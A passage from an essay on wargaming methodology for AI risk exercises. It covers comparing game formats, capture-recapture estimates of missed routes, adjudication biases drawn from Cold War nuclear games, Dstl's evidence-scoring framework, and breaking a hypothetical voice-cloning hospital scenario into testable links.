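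The notetakers would need the same instructions in every room. The unscripted route that two players found in the scripted version of the emergency should count, even though it never affected events. If notetakers recorded only what happened in the story, the comparison would be biased against the scripted exercise. Routes that the control team invented should go on a separate list, since the players didn't find them.

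Time is harder to make fair, because some formats need much more of it than others. Suppose that 12 people in a five-hour game find three new and feasible routes, and 12 others find two in a two-hour discussion. The longer game has found more, but it has used 60 hours of people's time to the discussion's 24:

- longer game: 3 / 60 = 0.05 routes per person-hour
- shorter discussion: 2 / 24 = 0.083 routes per person-hour

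An organiser with a single free day might prefer the longer game, while one with a fixed budget for experts might prefer several discussions. The researchers should therefore report both totals and rates.

Jones would probably have objected to the whole plan. He thought that if the same people played a series of games, what they learned would bias the later ones, and that using different players would make mechanical comparison impossible. RAND's history supports him. In the early 1950s, its mathematicians and social scientists both ran games about nuclear war. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. If one division had played a matrix game and the other a seminar game, an observer might have mistaken a difference between the players for an effect of the format.

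Random assignment deals with this only if there are enough groups. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants in total. Ten runs of the same size in each of the five conditions would take 595 people, including 50 epidemiologists. That many people would be hard to recruit, but a smaller test with two formats and the list-writers would still be useful.

Earlier research provides some of the methods needed to compare game formats. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) uses three RAND games to offer judgements about how a game's structure affects decisions. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) presents a crisis game designed so that researchers could record it, change an important variable and run it again. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) uses the 2018 International Crisis Wargame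 to argue for treating wargames as experiments, with repeated runs and controlled conditions. A test of formats would need these too, but would keep the scenario fixed and change the rules of play.

### How many routes are left?

Even the winning format might find only a small share of the unscripted routes. Ecologists face a similar problem in estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later make a second catch. If 40 per cent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 per cent of all the fish. Software engineers use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it separately.

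Suppose that one group finds 12 routes in the hospital emergency and another finds 10, and that 4 of these are the same. The first group had already found 40 per cent of the second group's routes. If it found the same share of all the routes, the total is:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Between them, the groups have seen 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 routes, so about 12 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It would be 40 if the groups had 3 routes in common and 24 if they had 5. The judges might easily disagree about one match, because a route, unlike a fish, has no natural unit. For example, they might disagree about whether a cloned voice that keeps patients at home is the same route as a false text message that does so.

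The method also assumes that the groups search independently. If their members have read the same articles about AI and share the same ideas about what might go wrong, they will find more of the same routes. Suppose that this raises the overlap from 4 to 8:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The groups have now seen 14 different routes, and the search looks almost finished. There may still be 30.

Groups that never influence each other can produce the same mistake, because some routes are much easier to find than others. Imagine that the emergency really contains 30 routes. Ten are obvious, and each group has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other 20 are obscure, with a chance of only 10 per cent. On average:

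- each group finds 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.1 = 10 routes
- the two groups have 10 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.1² = 6.6 routes in common
- the estimated total is about 10 × 10 / 6.6 = 15.2

The groups have seen about 13 routes, which is less than half of the total, although they seem to have found nearly all of them. Most of the routes they missed are obscure. In an exercise that crosses several fields, these will often depend on a fact that only one specialist knows, and such facts tend not to come up in discussion.

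The estimate can also be too high. If one group consists mostly of security engineers and the other mostly of doctors, they may have only one route in common, and the estimate jumps to 120. This is another reason to give every group the same mix of specialists.

The designers' sealed list offers a separate check. If it contains 20 feasible routes and a group finds only 5 of them, the group has probably also missed many routes that aren't on the list. The result also shows the designers how hard their own routes are to see, as with Schelling's hidden face. But designers and players may also have read the same articles, and none of these estimates can account for a route that none of them could have thought of.

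## What does a route found in play establish?

A route that players find is only a hypothesis, so a count of routes is not a count of discoveries. In the scripted version of the hospital emergency, two people noticed that a fake recording could send intravenous fluid to the wrong hospitals. This shows that people with their knowledge could think of the route from the information they had. Success in a matrix game adds only that the group found the route convincing or rolled well. Neither game shows that a cloned voice would keep sick people at home, or that a real supplier distributes fluid according to admissions.

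The two games also don't show that anyone would choose to follow the route. *Politically unthinkable* discusses this problem in American debates about a Soviet first strike during the Cold War. It argues that technical criticism of such scenarios is not enough, and that designers should include the political factors seen in real crises between nuclear states. A strike can be technically feasible even if no leader would order it. Similarly, a criminal group that wants a ransom may not want news coverage of dying patients, even if its recording works well.

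### An order that nobody confirmed

The political scientist Reid Pauly searched the records of American political-military games for reasons why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. His study covers 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, according to Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*. Senior officials in these games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the control team asked them directly whether they would.

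Burns and colleagues summarise one of the few exceptions, which Pauly described at the Naval War College's 2022 forum. A Red team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a contingent order for a pre-emptive strike. In the game, this counted as a decision to use nuclear weapons, although the team never got the chance to give the order. A forum participant objected that the strike might be a product of the game's mechanics. The team had written its order well before the situation arose, and the participant said it was "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order", so control should have asked whether the team still wanted to go ahead.

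The Red players said that they couldn't think of anything else and that "had we had more time to discuss we might not have used them". That sounds more like a hurried decision than an order carried out without the players. Either way, the design of the game helped produce the result, through control's ruling or through time pressure. A record of what the team wanted at the time would have shown which mattered more.

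The objection is a good one if a real government would have had to confirm the order. But some organisations act on instructions given in advance, and a game about one of them should let a conditional order take effect without confirmation. Suppose the health ministry writes, "If a third hospital loses its ordering system, disconnect them all." If the real ministry would need a minister's approval at that point, control should stop and ask the player. If software would carry out the instruction automatically, asking would give the player a second chance that the real minister wouldn't have.

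### Other ways to manufacture a result

Some pressures affect every decision in a game. According to an article in War on the Rocks, games give players a strong bias towards action, contrary to reality. Players have only a few turns and may feel they are wasting one if they wait. On the other hand, people at the Naval War College forum suspected that players in the Cold War games avoided nuclear weapons partly because they didn't want their peers to think them warmongers. These pressures can push in opposite directions, so an analyst can't simply correct for them.

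A result that goes against the design is therefore especially interesting. Ludvik quotes the record of a game called DETEX, whose designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Their refusal is better evidence of reluctance than a refusal in a game that gave players no reason to consider the weapons. Ludvik sees that weakness in another game, POLEX I, which Pauly's appendix describes only as a "Poland crisis". If the crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, it would not be surprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

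The choice of players can matter just as much. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. If a student playing a president in a game about AI orders an attack on a data centre, that may be better evidence of how students act than of how a president would act.

Analysts can also change a result after the game ends. Pauly sorted players' explanations for not using nuclear weapons into five kinds, and Ludvik found roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one case, players said they saw no real role for the weapons and also feared escalation. Pauly classified this as deterrence, though he could also have classified it as a judgement that the weapons weren't practical.

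By Pauly's count, deterrence came up in 12 games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three and the fear of setting a precedent in one. Burns and colleagues' summary of his talk gives deterrence, practicality and reputation as the main reasons, but its last paragraph says that policymakers often cited ethics, which would mislead anyone who read only that paragraph.

### Checking a result

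The most basic safeguard is to record why control made each ruling, and what the players intended, before anyone knows how the game ends. In the hospital emergency, "the recording halved admissions in the east" is much less useful than a note that the epidemiologist expected a smaller fall and the facilitator overruled her. Someone can later check their disagreement against what happened after real false alarms.

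Repeated runs, like RAND's, help to separate a recurring idea from one group's peculiarity, but they don't remove a fault in the rules. If control always treats contingent orders as decisions, ten runs may all produce an unwanted strike because of that rule. To find such a fault, the organisers have to change the rule or assumption they suspect and play again. For example, they could keep the fake recording but let lorries move fluid between hospitals every night. If the eastern hospitals no longer run out, the route depends on slow deliveries at least as much as on AI.

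Reviewers should also be independent of anyone who wants a particular answer. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends an independent board to examine everything from the assumptions to the adjudication and analysis, and would let the game's sponsor play Red but not play Blue or adjudicate. It also advises keeping the design as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, provided these don't drive the game. This may make the sponsor more willing to accept the findings, but it seems a poor way to look for dangers the sponsor hasn't thought of.

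### Scoring the evidence

Dstl developed a more formal method for its studies of land warfare. Pearce (2018), in *A Technical Overview of the Evidence Framework Approach*, describes five criteria for the evidence behind a claim and four for the validity of the methods. The last column below applies them to the hospital route after a single game:

| Criterion | What assessors consider | The hospital route |
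|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much of the problem the work covered, including errors and uncertainties | One outbreak in one city |
| Relevance | Whether the sources bear on this problem, and how big a leap the finding requires | Players' experience of other emergencies |
| Objectivity | How far other people have challenged the sources and findings | Only the other players have |
| Quantity | The number and variety of methods, or the track record of a single method | One game |
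| Consistency | Whether the finding fits the wider evidence better than other explanations do | Nobody has looked yet |
| Face validity | Whether the people concerned recognise the problem | Hospital managers probably would |
| Criterion validity | Whether the work examined the thing itself or a suitable substitute | Players guessed what patients would do |
| Construct validity | Whether the work represents the causes and their connections adequately | Uncertain until the supplier explains its rules |
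| Content validity | Whether the work is broad and detailed enough to support the conclusion | No real figures for the use of fluid |

Assessors rate each criterion from 1 (best) to 4 and add up the two groups separately. The first total, from 5 to 20, indicates the claim's "warrant", or how well the evidence supports it. The second runs from 4 to 16. Together, the totals place the claim on a confidence scale from very low to very high. Pearce warns against reading this rating as a probability.

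Claims with the same total can have very different evidence behind them. Evidence scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 add up to 10, and so do 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4. The second claim might rest on excellent work that nobody has managed to confirm. Pearce acknowledges that the equal weighting of the criteria needs more research. NATO's SAS-139 group on analytical wargaming has its own version, with different names for some of the criteria.

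In one Dstl study, it took only a morning's discussion to classify ten insights, though most were presumably simpler than the hospital route. Pearce describes three insights from a wargame in the study. The first had also come up in other studies and scenarios, so the team gave it strong warrant, and the customer decided to act on it without further analysis. The second had appeared in several of the project's activities. The third was new, and the team discussed with the customer how to strengthen the evidence for it.

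An unscripted route will nearly always start with a low score for warrant, like the third insight. Anyone who ranks an exercise's results by warrant and reads only the top of the list will mainly see what earlier exercises had already found. A low score is a reason to investigate a new route, especially if the harm would be severe, and doesn't mean that the route is wrong.

The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub builds similar checks into its whole wargaming process, which has five stages: defining the question, designing the game, running it, analysing the data and reporting. Analysts first choose the question and the data needed to answer it, and the designer builds the game around these. They use a wargaming version of Dstl's framework at the start to set the quality of evidence they need, and again at the end to judge whether they have achieved it.

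The Hub also distinguishes "first impressions", which come from an initial look at the raw data, from "findings", which analysts have verified with the planned method. The person who commissioned the game sees preliminary findings within 48 to 72 hours, and the formal report usually follows in two to four weeks. This should keep people from basing policy on a vivid moment from the last turn before analysts have checked it. But a verified finding may still be false outside the game. For example, analysts can verify that four out of five groups sent the fluid west, but that doesn't show where a real supplier would send it.

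Answering that question requires evidence from elsewhere. *Meta-Synthesis Framework to Understand Results across Defense Experiments, Studies, and Wargames*, by Bharadvaj, Laird and colleagues, proposes a way to judge when results from experiments, studies and wargames are together enough to support a conclusion.

### From a route to a test

To find out whether a route involving AI is real, someone has to break it into claims that others can check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the steps between them. Chin usually treats a model's capability as the hazard, since the same capability can do good or harm. In the hospital route, the hazard is a tool that can imitate a particular official's voice. The event is that sick people in the east of the city stay at home, and the consequence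 is that their hospitals lack fluid when they finally arrive.

The next steps are to mark where AI matters, have a specialist examine each link, choose a test or historical comparison, and write down in advance what would count against it:

| Link | Does AI matter? | Who checks it? | Test or comparison | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners believe that an official made the recording | Yes | Specialist in synthetic speech | Volunteers listen by telephone to real officials, human mimics and cloned voices | Volunteers can tell that the clones are fake |
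| Sick people stay at home | Perhaps, if AI makes the message more persuasive | Epidemiologist and communication specialist | Hospital attendance after earlier false or mistaken warnings | Attendance hardly fell |
| The supplier sends less fluid east | Only if the supplier plans deliveries with AI | Supply manager | The supplier's written rules and its records of past shortages | It uses older figures or keeps a reserve for each district |
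| Patients arrive before more fluid does | No | Epidemiologist and supply manager | Records of how fast patients get worse and how long deliveries take | Lorries can bring more within a day |

The test includes human mimics to show what AI adds. If volunteers believe a good mimic as often as a cloned voice, the route may still be dangerous, but cloning hasn't made individual recordings more convincing. Cloning might still matter by making hundreds of recordings easy to produce, which would need a different test.

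The third link is probably the easiest to check. If the supplier keeps a reserve for each district, the route fails there, however good the voices are. A team that cared only about AI could spend months on the first link without calling the supplier to ask.

Chin also compares each risk with a historical precedent. There may be no precedent for the whole hospital route, but each link can have its own. For instance, past warnings might show how many people stay at home, even if none used a cloned voice.

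Failed tests of AI systems need particularly careful interpretation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. "The model couldn't do it" is therefore too vague to refute a link. The team should state which model it will test, with what tools and how much computing power, and repeat the test when better models appear. A successful test can show that a model is able to do something, but not that a criminal would use it that way.

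The whole chain may fail even if every link passes its test. Volunteers might believe a recording in a test but ignore it when their child is seriously ill. Chin distinguishes linear routes from non-linear ones, in which feedback and small failures can combine into something much larger. News of a shortage in the east might send worried people in the west to hospital early, where they would use up the fluid too. Testing the four links separately would not reveal this, so the specialists should also examine how the links interact, perhaps in another game that uses the test results.

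AISI has taken part in both kinds of work. It developed the European exercises of Shamir and colleagues with RAND Europe and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The exercises were meant to help senior officials engage with the risks in practice, so turning the officials' ideas into new tests of AI models would be a further step.

### When control says no

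An analyst can just as easily discard a good route because control ruled that it failed. Pete Pellegrino warned that biases affect expert adjudicators, especially in unfamiliar situations. Control may also have other reasons for a ruling, such as wanting to keep Blue's fleet in play in Millennium Challenge.

Sometimes a route fails only because of the dice. Suppose that a step really has a 30 per cent chance of success. It will fail in most games, and the chance that it fails in three independent runs is:

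0.7³ = 0.343, or 34.3 per cent

Three failures are thus quite compatible with a serious danger. An attacker may also be able to try more than once. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, or 83.2 per cent

AI could make it very easy to repeat an attempt, but the attempts won't be independent if the same obstacle stops them all. If control rules that patients would telephone the hospital before believing a recording, a hundred more recordings might achieve nothing. This ruling is a claim about patients, and the epidemiologist can check it just as they would check a claim that helped a route succeed. The failed route should stay on the list, with the reason it failed, in case the criminals also think of blocking the telephone lines.
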